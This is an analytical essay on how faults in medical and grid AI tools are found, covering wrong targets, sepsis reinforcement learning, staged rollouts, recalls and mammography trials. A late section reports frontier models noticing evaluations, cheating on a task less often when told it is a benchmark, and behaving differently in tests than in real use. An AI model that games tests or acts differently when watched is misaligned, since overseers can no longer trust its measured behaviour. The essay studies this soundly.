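Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, because a doctor who expects the software to mark a growth may search less actively. But nobody randomised the doctors to work with or without AI over those months. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one), so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed alone before. If the software works, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain that more easily than loss of skill.

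If the drop does reflect lost skill, hospitals that compare a tool with how staff worked before it arrived will misjudge the effect of switching it off. Suppose an update damages the software and the detection rate with AI falls from 25.3% to 24%. A manager who remembers the 28.4% rate from before AI would switch the software off and expect an improvement. The rate would fall to about 22.4%, which means 16 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000. Keeping the faulty software for a few weeks while doctors regained their skill might do less harm. To know which is better, a hospital has to measure how well its staff work without the tool now, for instance by having them do some examinations without it every month.

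A rollback needs available staff as well as skill. If CAISO reassigned some of its reviewers because Genie had saved them time, it could still switch Genie off, but it would have to find people for up to 40 hours of manual review a day. Knuckey describes a wider loss of expertise as experienced workers retire, including some who can tell by listening whether a substation is working properly. Utilities hope to use AI to preserve such knowledge. Recorded procedures are useful, but staff still have to practise them so they can use them when the software fails.

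### When human review helps

Reviewers are most likely to catch an error when they have time to look, evidence that did not come from the tool, and enough skill to reach a conclusion without it. The engineers who reran a finished connection study had all three, since they had already worked out the answer by hand. An operator who has to answer a yes-or-no prompt while a line is overloaded may have none of them.

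Institutions can create some of this independence by asking people for their own judgement before they see the tool's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer overall. Recording an answer first therefore protects against a bad tool but loses some of the benefit of a good one. That tradeoff is reasonable in a tool's early months, when nobody yet knows whether the tool is good.

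It also makes sense to require stronger safeguards where an error would do more damage. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, a guide from Idaho National Laboratory, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) ask utilities to sort possible uses of AI into four levels of consequence and choose safeguards to match. They describe AI as an assistant to human judgement, but also tell utilities to look for engineering controls, which do not depend on a person noticing a problem.

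Knuckey saw one such control in a demonstration of a simulated substation. An operator told the software to open a disconnector, a switch that can be dangerous to open under load. The software refused because a circuit breaker had to be opened first. A rule like this works however tired the operator is. But software had derived this rule from the utility's written procedures, without an engineer coding it by hand. A mistake in that step could block a necessary action or allow a dangerous one, so an engineer would need to check the rules. Checking the rules is a better use of human review than approving each action in an emergency, because the engineer can take days and test them on a simulated grid.

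## Whether the faults found count as misalignment

Staged tests and human reviewers have caught many faults in hospital and grid tools, but most were inaccuracies, such as the Toronto kidney model's trouble with image files or ERCOT's holiday error. The developers had chosen a sensible target, but the tool predicted it inaccurately. Staff found such errors in silent trials, in parallel runs or when forecasts were visibly wrong.

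Misalignment is harder to find than other faults because a misaligned tool can score well on the measure its developers chose. This has happened in hospitals when developers trained a model on the wrong target, and it could also happen when a tool changes the outcomes that people use to score it. The most alarming kind of misalignment would be a tool that behaves differently when tested than in use, and none of these tools is known to have done that.

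### Why a pneumonia model rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict each pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

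The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Doctors at a project meeting considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

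The model estimated the risk of death under usual care, but doctors needed to know the risk if they sent the patient home. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die under usual care and 13% would die at home. A model trained on the records would estimate asthmatics' risk at 5% and make them the first candidates for going home, although this would raise their risk by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 for other patients.

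Neither testing the model on more records nor running a silent trial would have exposed this, because the asthmatics in both would probably have received intensive care too. The predictions would have started to fail only when doctors acted on them.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. They still decided not to use the network, because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive care, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma error too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

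Their caution meant giving up some accuracy, but it looks even better in hindsight. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The team had feared further errors of this kind. The readable model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 of random forests, which are much harder to read, so hospitals may not always have to choose between accuracy and a model they can inspect.

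### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

US health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex illnesses for extra help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Because Black patients have less access to care, the health system spends less on them, and the algorithm correctly predicted those lower costs. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

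Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists and costs $12,000 a year while the other cannot get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will still rank the second patient far below the first, so engineers could not fix the ranking by making the model more accurate.

The product scored 70 million people a year and "no one caught it", Obermeyer said in a talk covered by Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* (2021). The manufacturer, the hospitals that bought it, the doctors and the patients all missed the fault. The article does not give the software's age, so it does not show how many years the fault went unnoticed. But the number of people scored is by itself a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that faults will show up while a tool has few users.

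Obermeyer's team found the fault by comparing the scores with evidence of patients' health, such as signs of uncontrolled illness. This did not require slow adoption, or even access to the algorithm's inner workings. A hospital could have made the same comparison with old records before using the software on anyone, if somebody had thought to check whether the score reflected illness as well as cost. The team then worked with the company on a version that predicted several measures of health needs, which reduced the bias by 84%.

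### The AI Clinician

The pneumonia and cost models only made predictions, and people decided how to act on them. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends treatment. It suggests how much to give a patient with sepsis of both intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

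The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest reward over time. AlphaZero learned chess this way, but nobody can let a program experiment on patients, so the AI Clinician learned from the records of past treatment:

1. The developers divided each patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour steps.
2. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 "states", each covering patients with similar measurements.
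3. For every step, they noted the "action", meaning the doses of fluid and vasopressors that the doctor gave.
4. They estimated how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another.
5. They set a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.
6. The program worked backwards from these outcomes to find the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

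In its simplest form, the last step uses this equation, where V(s) is the value of state s and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to state s′:

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of the sum of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

If an action has an 80% chance of leading to a state worth 60 and a 20% chance of leading to one worth −40, it is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40. On this scale, 40 means a 70% chance of survival.

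*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, defended 90-day survival as "what matters to patients". It pointed out that treating patients to improve their blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen their survival. As a target, survival was therefore much closer than cost to what users wanted. The dispute was mainly about whether the system could identify which actions lead to survival.

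In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues doubted that the system could learn such strategies. One of their concerns, summarised in *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), was that such a system might recommend dangerous treatment for the sickest patients. Many of these patients die under the usual treatment, so its estimated value is reliably low. Few patients have received an unusual treatment, so its estimated value may be high by chance, and the system may then recommend it.

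Suppose that 60% of patients in one state die whatever the doctor does, and that only five of them received an unusually low dose. The chance that at most one of the five died is about 9%, and the low dose would then appear to cut mortality to 20% or less. A program that compares many such treatments across 750 states, and always picks the one with the highest estimate, will pick some of these flukes.

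Komorowski and colleagues had anticipated this and limited the system to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This was a sensible precaution, but in the remaining states, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen the recommended action 5% of the time or less.

The two teams also disagreed about how to test the system without using it on patients. The developers used a method that gives more weight to past patients whose doctors did what the system would have recommended. Jeter and colleagues found that, under this method, a policy of never giving either treatment usually appeared to do better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method had discarded everyone who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest patients. They said the AI Clinician did not benefit from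 this distortion, because on average it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

That is a reasonable defence of the AI Clinician, but it is worrying that the test can give a high score to withholding all treatment, which would be disastrous for patients in shock.

Jeter and colleagues built a different model and trained it on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so the AI Clinician may not make the same mistakes. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that their system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, so the argument took place at the right time, while the system was still at the research stage.

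### How four-hour steps can reverse cause and effect

Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was "quite coarse". Later researchers kept that interval in many sepsis models, and some have examined its effects. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. The comparison is difficult because changing the step also changes which patients qualify for the study and what counts as an action.

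Insulin, which lowers blood sugar, shows the danger most clearly. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises sharply at 9:00, a nurse increases the insulin at 9:15, and the blood sugar has fallen by 11:00. If a developer averages all the readings from 8:00 to noon, the average includes the effect of the higher dose. The model then learns to choose a dose using information that nobody has at 9:15. This fault is called look-ahead bias.

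The recommended fix is to pair each dose with readings from the previous window. This removes the look-ahead, but the nurse now appears to have responded to normal blood sugar between 4:00 and 8:00, and the sharp rise appears to have followed the insulin. A model trained on enough of these records could learn that insulin raises blood sugar.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied intensive care patients on insulin infusions and identified cases where a dose change followed a blood sugar reading. Grouping the records into fixed time windows reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of these cases, and wider windows made the problem worse. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

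They then ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal studies. A trained program acted as a competent doctor and produced the treatment records. The researchers used those records to train three kinds of model, some on the original timings and some on regular intervals. Every model trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated doctor, and up to 60% worse than models trained on the original timings.

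The usual test on past records missed the failure. For models trained on windowed data, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved, because it used the same distorted records. It was fairly accurate for models trained on the original timings. A hospital that relied on the test could have approved a model that treated patients worse than the hospital's doctors did.

These results come from a simulation of diabetes and do not show that the AI Clinician's advice was harmful. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may exaggerate the effect because it has fewer measurements than a real ward and random gaps between decisions. But four-hour windows are standard in sepsis research, and few developers have run a test that would reveal the problem. Of 50 healthcare studies of this kind from 2016 to 2026, 43 used data grouped or filled in at regular intervals,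 and only three tested a model prospectively on people.

A silent trial would help only partly. Doctors could notice strange recommendations by comparing the model's choices with their own, but no patient would receive the recommended dose, so nobody would learn whether it worked.

### Predictions that come true because doctors believe them

A tool can also look better because it has done harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer dying patients. It builds a model to predict who will live at least six months and gives radiotherapy only to them. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,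 so these were the patients it helped most. They then die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's measured accuracy rises.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 200 patients as likely to die. Under the usual treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others die. Doctors then stop treating flagged patients because they decide treatment is futile, and 90 of the next 100 flagged patients die. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which doctors give flagged patients a better treatment and only 30 die.

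| | Deaths among 100 flagged | Deaths among 100 unflagged | PPV | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment for everyone | 60 | 20 | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Treatment withheld from flagged patients | 90 | 20 | 90% | 82% | 89% |
| Better treatment for flagged patients | 30 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 53% |

When doctors withhold treatment based on the model's predictions, its sensitivity rises from 60 of 80 deaths correctly predicted to 90 of 110, and its specificity rises from 80 of 120 survivors to 80 of 90. Every measure improves even though 30 more people die. If doctors instead use the same predictions to save 30 people, every measure gets worse, and a manager who looked only at accuracy might switch the model off.

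Another common check is calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual death rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its launch has not usefully changed anyone's treatment, because any change that mattered would have moved the death rates away from the predictions. A calibration check would catch the change in the example, since 90% of flagged patients die instead of 60%. But hospitals often respond to such drift by updating the model, which would then give flagged patients a 90% risk and make treating them seem even more futile.

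To find such harm, they recommend a randomised trial in which only some clinicians have access to the model.

The proof covers a simple case, in which the model adds one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors had previously treated everyone alike. It shows that the harm is possible but does not establish how often it happens. In the closest real practice that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe, doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The paper does not show that those scores have harmed anyone.

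They also suggest that a model's low measured performance after launch, such as the Epic model's at Michigan, might partly reflect successful treatment. This is possible in principle, but version 1 of the Epic model also did worse than version 2 when researchers ran it silently on the same patients, with nobody acting on its scores.

### Who found the misaligned tools

The table sorts the faults that are at least candidates for misalignment. It includes the Epic model's billing-code label, another wrong target.

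| Fault | Kind | How it came to light | Use at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma rated as protective | Wrong target | Doctors read a rule from a simpler model | None |
| Cost in place of need | Wrong target | Outside researchers compared scores with illness | 70 million people a year |
| Billing codes in place of sepsis | Wrong target | Outside researchers used a clinical definition | Hundreds of hospitals |
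| Treatment advice learned from misleading records | Borderline | Critics reanalysed the method, and a later team used a simulator | Research only |
| Accuracy that rises with harm | Tool changes its own score | Mathematical proof | No confirmed case |

No silent trial or staged rollout exposed any of these faults. In the asthma case, the prospect of a clinical trial gave the team a reason to look closely, so staged adoption contributed to the discovery. Hospitals may also have noticed bad proxy labels and declined to buy the products, which would leave no public record. But the two wrong targets that reached wide use remained in use until researchers compared the output with what patients needed.

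Grid forecasters who rely on average error have a milder version of the problem. They can measure a shortage afterwards, while hospital records don't show the cost of care that patients needed but never received.

### Misalignment in miniature or design errors

These cases may be small examples of the problem that worries people about advanced AI. The cost algorithm predicted its target very well but did badly at what its users wanted, and ordinary accuracy tests could not reveal this. Improving a forecasting model usually makes its forecasts more accurate, but improving the cost model would not have stopped it from favouring healthier white patients.

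This reading is stronger for systems that choose actions. A prediction model trained on faulty records may err in either direction, but a system that always picks the action with the highest estimated value will disproportionately pick actions whose value the records exaggerate. Frost and colleagues' models did this even though their reward reflected outcomes that matter to patients, so a well-chosen reward is not enough to prevent it. Optimisation turns the initial inaccuracy into a consistent tendency to choose bad treatments.

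Obermeyer's own explanation suggests that the faults are design errors, like a badly placed valve in a chemical plant, rather than misalignment. "Algorithms are just doing what we tell them to do," he said, and people should be angry at themselves for choosing to predict cost. The pneumonia model had no aim that conflicted with its developers' aims, and it did nothing to stop them changing the weight on asthma. Once people understood the cost algorithm's fault, they could remove most of the bias by choosing different labels. A system with its own goals might behave well only while people were checking it, or resist correction, and none of these tools could do either.

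The design-error reading fits the cost algorithm well, since people designed it to predict cost. It fits the AI Clinician less well, because its developers made survival the goal and critics still had reason to fear that it would recommend treatments that didn't serve that goal. The cost algorithm clearly counts as misaligned if the term covers any system that optimises the wrong thing, but that doesn't make it a small version of a deceptive system.

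The difference between the two readings matters most when the record is used to make predictions. Hospitals used the cost algorithm on tens of millions of people without noticing that its target was wrong, although the software concealed nothing and a comparison with patients' health was enough to reveal the fault. This suggests they would struggle to notice a wrong target in a system that could conceal it. The algorithm's later correction is much weaker evidence that they would succeed, because the audit relied on the software giving the same scores whether or not anyone was checking.

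## How long a staged rollout must run to find a fault

A staged rollout can find a fault only if it runs long enough for the fault to occur and for somebody to notice it. The time needed depends mainly on how rare the fault is and how many people use the tool each day. With figures for both, we can work out how slow a rollout has to be and what we would lose by making it faster.

### The rule of three

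Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an AI assistant, and each use carries a chance p of dangerous advice. The chance of safe advice is 1 − p, so the chance of n safe uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the hospital needs enough uses to bring that figure down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It also works in reverse, so after n uses without a fault, the hospital can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3 ÷ n.

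If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a hospital needs about 30,000 uses to be likely to see it. At 50 uses a day, that takes 600 days. Twenty such hospitals that share their reports need 30 days.

| Fault rate | Uses needed | One hospital | Twenty hospitals sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 days | 30 days |
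| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years | 300 days |

Common faults appear quickly, however cautious the hospital is. The Toronto model flagged every kidney, and the problem was clear after only a handful of infants. For rarer faults, extending the trial helps less than one might hope. A clean six-month trial at one hospital rules out faults more common than about 1 in 3,000, and a clean two-year trial rules out those more common than about 1 in 12,000.

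### Why speed multiplies the harm

If each use has a probability p of producing a fault, the expected number of faults in n uses is n × p, which reaches three after 3 ÷ p uses, whatever the pace of the rollout. One hospital would take 600 days to reach three expected cases of dangerous advice, and a thousand hospitals would take about 14 hours. A fast rollout therefore does not harm more patients before the fault becomes apparent.

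The difference comes afterwards. A doctor has to report the first case, someone has to work out that the assistant was to blame, and managers have to decide to switch it off. Until they do, the faults continue:

further faults = p × uses per hospital per day × number of hospitals × days of delay

If this takes 180 days, one hospital has about 0.9 further faults (0.0001 × 50 × 180), and a thousand hospitals have about 900. The table also gives the average number of uses until the first fault, which is 1 ÷ p, or a third of the number needed for 95% confidence.

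| Hospitals | Average wait for the first fault | Average time until switch-off | Further faults during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 days | 380 days | 0.9 |
| 20 | 10 days | 190 days | 18 |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | 180 days | 900 |

Expanding from one hospital to 20 halves the time until switch-off but adds about 17 faults. Expanding from 20 to 1,000 shortens that time by only ten more days and adds 882 faults. Once a rollout is large enough to produce the first fault within days, making it larger barely helps people learn of the fault sooner, because nearly all the remaining time is human delay.

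This gives Narayanan and Kapoor a good argument for stages, but not for very slow ones. On these figures, if the tool is badly needed, 20 hospitals with a shared reporting system would be a better first stage than one hospital. Advocates of speed can also point out that cutting the delay from 180 days to 18 prevents as many faults as cutting the rollout from 1,000 hospitals to 100. But to keep further faults down to 0.9, 1,000 hospitals would have to act within about four hours. That may be possible when software crashes, but it is hard to imagine for bad medical advice.

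### When the sums are too optimistic

The calculation assumes that uses are independent, that staff recognise a fault when they see one, and that hospitals share their reports.

Repeated predictions about one patient are not independent. The Epic sepsis model calculates a score every 15 minutes, so a hospital with 50 patients produces 4,800 scores a day and would pass 30,000 within a week. But most of those scores repeat much the same information about the same 50 people, so the hospital should use the number of patients as its sample size.

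Faults that appear only in rare weather are even harder to find. If temperatures fall drastically in one winter in ten, a grid operator needs a trial of 29 winters for a 95% chance of seeing such a fall. Adding neighbouring operators hardly shortens the trial, because a storm like Elliott hits them all at once.

Staff may also fail to recognise a fault. If they notice only one case in ten, as may happen with missed sepsis alerts, the rollout must run for 300,000 uses instead of 30,000, and by then about 30 patients will have received dangerous advice.

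Finally, suppose the 20 hospitals don't share their reports. In 30 days, each has only a 14% chance of seeing the fault even once, and a hospital that sees a single case could easily take it for a fluke.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Actual detection times vary widely. ERCOT's staff took little more than two weeks to find the double holiday adjustment in their forecasts, while the Epic model had been in hospitals for about four years when Michigan's researchers published their test. Recalls provide a broader sample, though a recall may be only a correction, such as a software fix, rather than the removal of a device.

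*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA against the agency's recall records up to November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Of these events, 43% came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without any reported clinical validation had nearly three times the odds of a recall.

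The early cluster of recalls fits the rule of three, which implies that common faults appear soon after release. The cluster also suggests that testing before release could have found many of these faults. But rarer faults kept appearing, and the share of devices with a recall rose from about 3.4% within one year of clearance to 8.2% within five.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled, and found a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. The middle half of the recalls took between 263 and 1,092 days. Suppose a typical device was in 100 hospitals, each using it 50 times a day. A fault that occurred once in 10,000 uses would then appear after two days on average. A wait of 458 days implies that the fault was extremely rare, that hospitals adopted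 the device slowly, or that people took most of that time to recognise the fault and act on it. The recall records don't show which of these explanations applies, because they give the date of the recall but not of the first failure.

A silent trial could not have found the most common problems reported for the recalled devices, which concerned how people used them and included failures to use the software as its manufacturer expected.

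The median probably understates the true delay. Many of the devices were fairly new when the studies ended, so their late recalls had not happened yet. Recalls can also take years to resolve. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Hospitals may have stopped using a device or worked around its fault in the meantime, but an assumed delay of 180 days does not look pessimistic.

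### Software that found no more cancers

A recall requires somebody to notice that a device has gone wrong. Early computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms marked suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, and a radiologist then looked at them again. Its fault was that it did not help, which no single use could reveal.

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography in 1998. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* reports that fewer than 5% of potential users adopted it until Medicare agreed to pay more for mammograms read with it. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that the share of digital screening mammograms in the United States read with CAD then rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

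Early studies were promising. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* mentions a large British trial in which one radiologist with CAD did about as well as two without it. The benefit did not carry over to everyday practice in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a study of community clinics between 1998 and 2002 in which CAD made radiologists less accurate overall. Another study, published in July 2011, found that CAD led radiologists to call back more healthy women for further tests without catching a larger share of cancers. One of the largest studies, covering 271 radiologists and 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, also found no gain in accuracy.

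CAD was costing more than $400 million a year by then. Even so, over 92% of American facilities that offered digital mammography had a CAD system by 2016, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*

This slow adoption did not protect anyone from an unhelpful tool. The records from 1998 to 2002 contained evidence of the problem before most of the growth. Hospitals had years to examine such evidence, but higher payments gave them a reason to buy CAD whatever the evidence showed.

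The rule of three does not apply to a tool that merely fails to help, because there is no event to wait for. A hospital has to compare two rates instead, which takes far more patients. In Swedish screening, radiologists find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so 600 women are enough for a 95% chance of seeing one cancer. To find out whether a tool raises the rate from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, researchers need about this many women in each of two groups:

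n ≈ 7.85 × [0.0050 × 0.9950 + 0.0064 × 0.9936] ÷ (0.0064 − 0.0050)² ≈ 45,000

The factor 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. One clinic screening 50 women a day would need about five years to reach the total of 90,000, while twenty clinics working at the same rate would need three months.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Swedish researchers have since run a trial of this size with a modern AI system. The trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned women in the public screening programme to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim safety check on the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so at that stage the researchers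 could say only that AI had not made detection worse.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis that put the rates at 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a rise of 29%, and found that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *The Lancet* published the full results, for about 106,000 women, in January 2026. They include interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and are the best sign of what screening missed. There were 12% fewer of these with AI, but chance could explain that difference. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI.

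Extra clinics can recruit enough patients sooner, but researchers still have to wait for the disease to develop. Interval cancers can take up to two years to appear.

The wait may also have delayed some diagnoses. Norway's screening programme examines about 250,000 women a year. If AI would raise detection there by 1.4 per 1,000, as in Sweden, radiologists miss about 350 cancers each year that they could have found with it. Many of those women will be diagnosed later, and some of the cancers might never have harmed them, so this is not a count of deaths. But CAD had also looked promising in early studies, and a country that bought AI on similar evidence could not have known whether it would get Sweden's result or CAD's.

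### When the model changes before the test ends

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial product. Version 2.1 was available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the full results came out, so a hospital that waited for them may now be buying a version the trial didn't test.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares an old and a new version on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018. The new version was better on average, giving the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old version. Among 200 interval cancers, the old version gave the highest score to 90 and the new version to 89, but the update raised 23 cancers to the highest score and lowered 24 from it.

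The trial's findings are probably still a good guide, since the new version does the same job and ranks patients better, but they are weaker evidence about any particular kind of tumour. A hospital can repeat Larsen and colleagues' comparison on its own stored images much faster than it could run a trial, though it will not learn how radiologists respond to the new scores.

General-purpose models change much faster. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, later that month, announced two cheaper models in the same family in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. A hospital that began a 600-day trial of Astra at its release would finish in the spring of 2028. If a vendor replaces its model every 90 days, one hospital gets 4,500 uses of each version and has a 36% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. Seven hospitals sharing reports would reach 95% within the 90 days,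 but they would have to start again with the next version unless they had good reason to think it would fail in the same way.

A hospital could refuse updates until its trial ends. That makes the trial valid, but patients go without any improvements, and the vendor may stop supporting the old version.

### When a longer test does not help

The rule of three also assumes that a fault is as likely in a trial as in later use, which may not be true of a general-purpose model that can recognise a test. If it isn't, a trial without faults gives an upper bound on the fault rate only under test conditions, and a longer trial of the same kind may add no information about the rate in later use.

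Frontier models, the most capable ones available, now often suspect that they are being tested. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee such models are weakening.

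A model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave as it would in real use, so figures that link test awareness to a model's choices are more relevant. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) quotes such figures from Anthropic in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a reviewer linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post complains that Anthropic gave little idea of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

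*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task. They also show how quickly this kind of evidence goes out of date, because peralice had reported only four days earlier that models often went on cheating when a test was obvious.

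Models can also behave less safely in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. The tests checked how an AI agent responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for greatly improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the description was correct. A hospital that relied on such tests might reject a safe assistant.

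This research gives hospitals a reason to distrust a fault rate measured only in staged tests, whether that rate is high or low. However, none of the research involved sepsis alerts or grid control rooms, and it does not show that a medical assistant would hide dangerous advice.

Reviewers could instead test the model during ordinary use by picking real cases at random and checking them afterwards, so that nothing in a case would indicate whether it would be reviewed. This would catch a model whose behavior got worse as soon as the formal trial ended, but not one that behaved well until it was more widely used.

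The disadvantage is that patients encounter the faults while reviewers look for them. Suppose 20 hospitals use the assistant a combined 1,000 times a day, and reviewers have time to check 50 of those uses. They again need 600 days for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. By then the assistant will have given dangerous advice about 60 times, and reviewers will have seen, on average, three of those cases.

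## Whether institutions still set the pace of adoption

Reviewers can check a random sample of an assistant's advice only if the hospital knows that its doctors are using the assistant. Silent trials and staged rollouts also require the hospital to know. The AI Futures Project argues that chatbots have mostly bypassed institutions, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The true share at the time was probably far lower, but doctors' use of AI has since grown so much that the argument has better support now than that figure gave it.

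### Where the 76% came from

The AI Futures Project describes its source only as "a study a year ago", but the 76% figure and the date match a 2024 poll by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. According to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), only doctors who already used general-purpose language models could take part. The poll therefore found that 76% of users consulted these models for clinical decisions, but it did not measure how many doctors were users. If 30% of doctors had been users, about 23% of all doctors would have consulted the models for clinical decisions.

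The sample was also small. epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024) reports a sample of 107 doctors, so the 76% represents about 81 people. Scott Alexander, who practises in the San Francisco Bay Area, thought the figure felt right, but it may well have been accurate for that area and not for the country as a whole.

In the poll, 97% of doctors said they checked the chatbot's answers in some way, for instance against published studies. Checking may protect the patient, but each doctor checks alone, so the hospital does not learn how often the chatbot is wrong.

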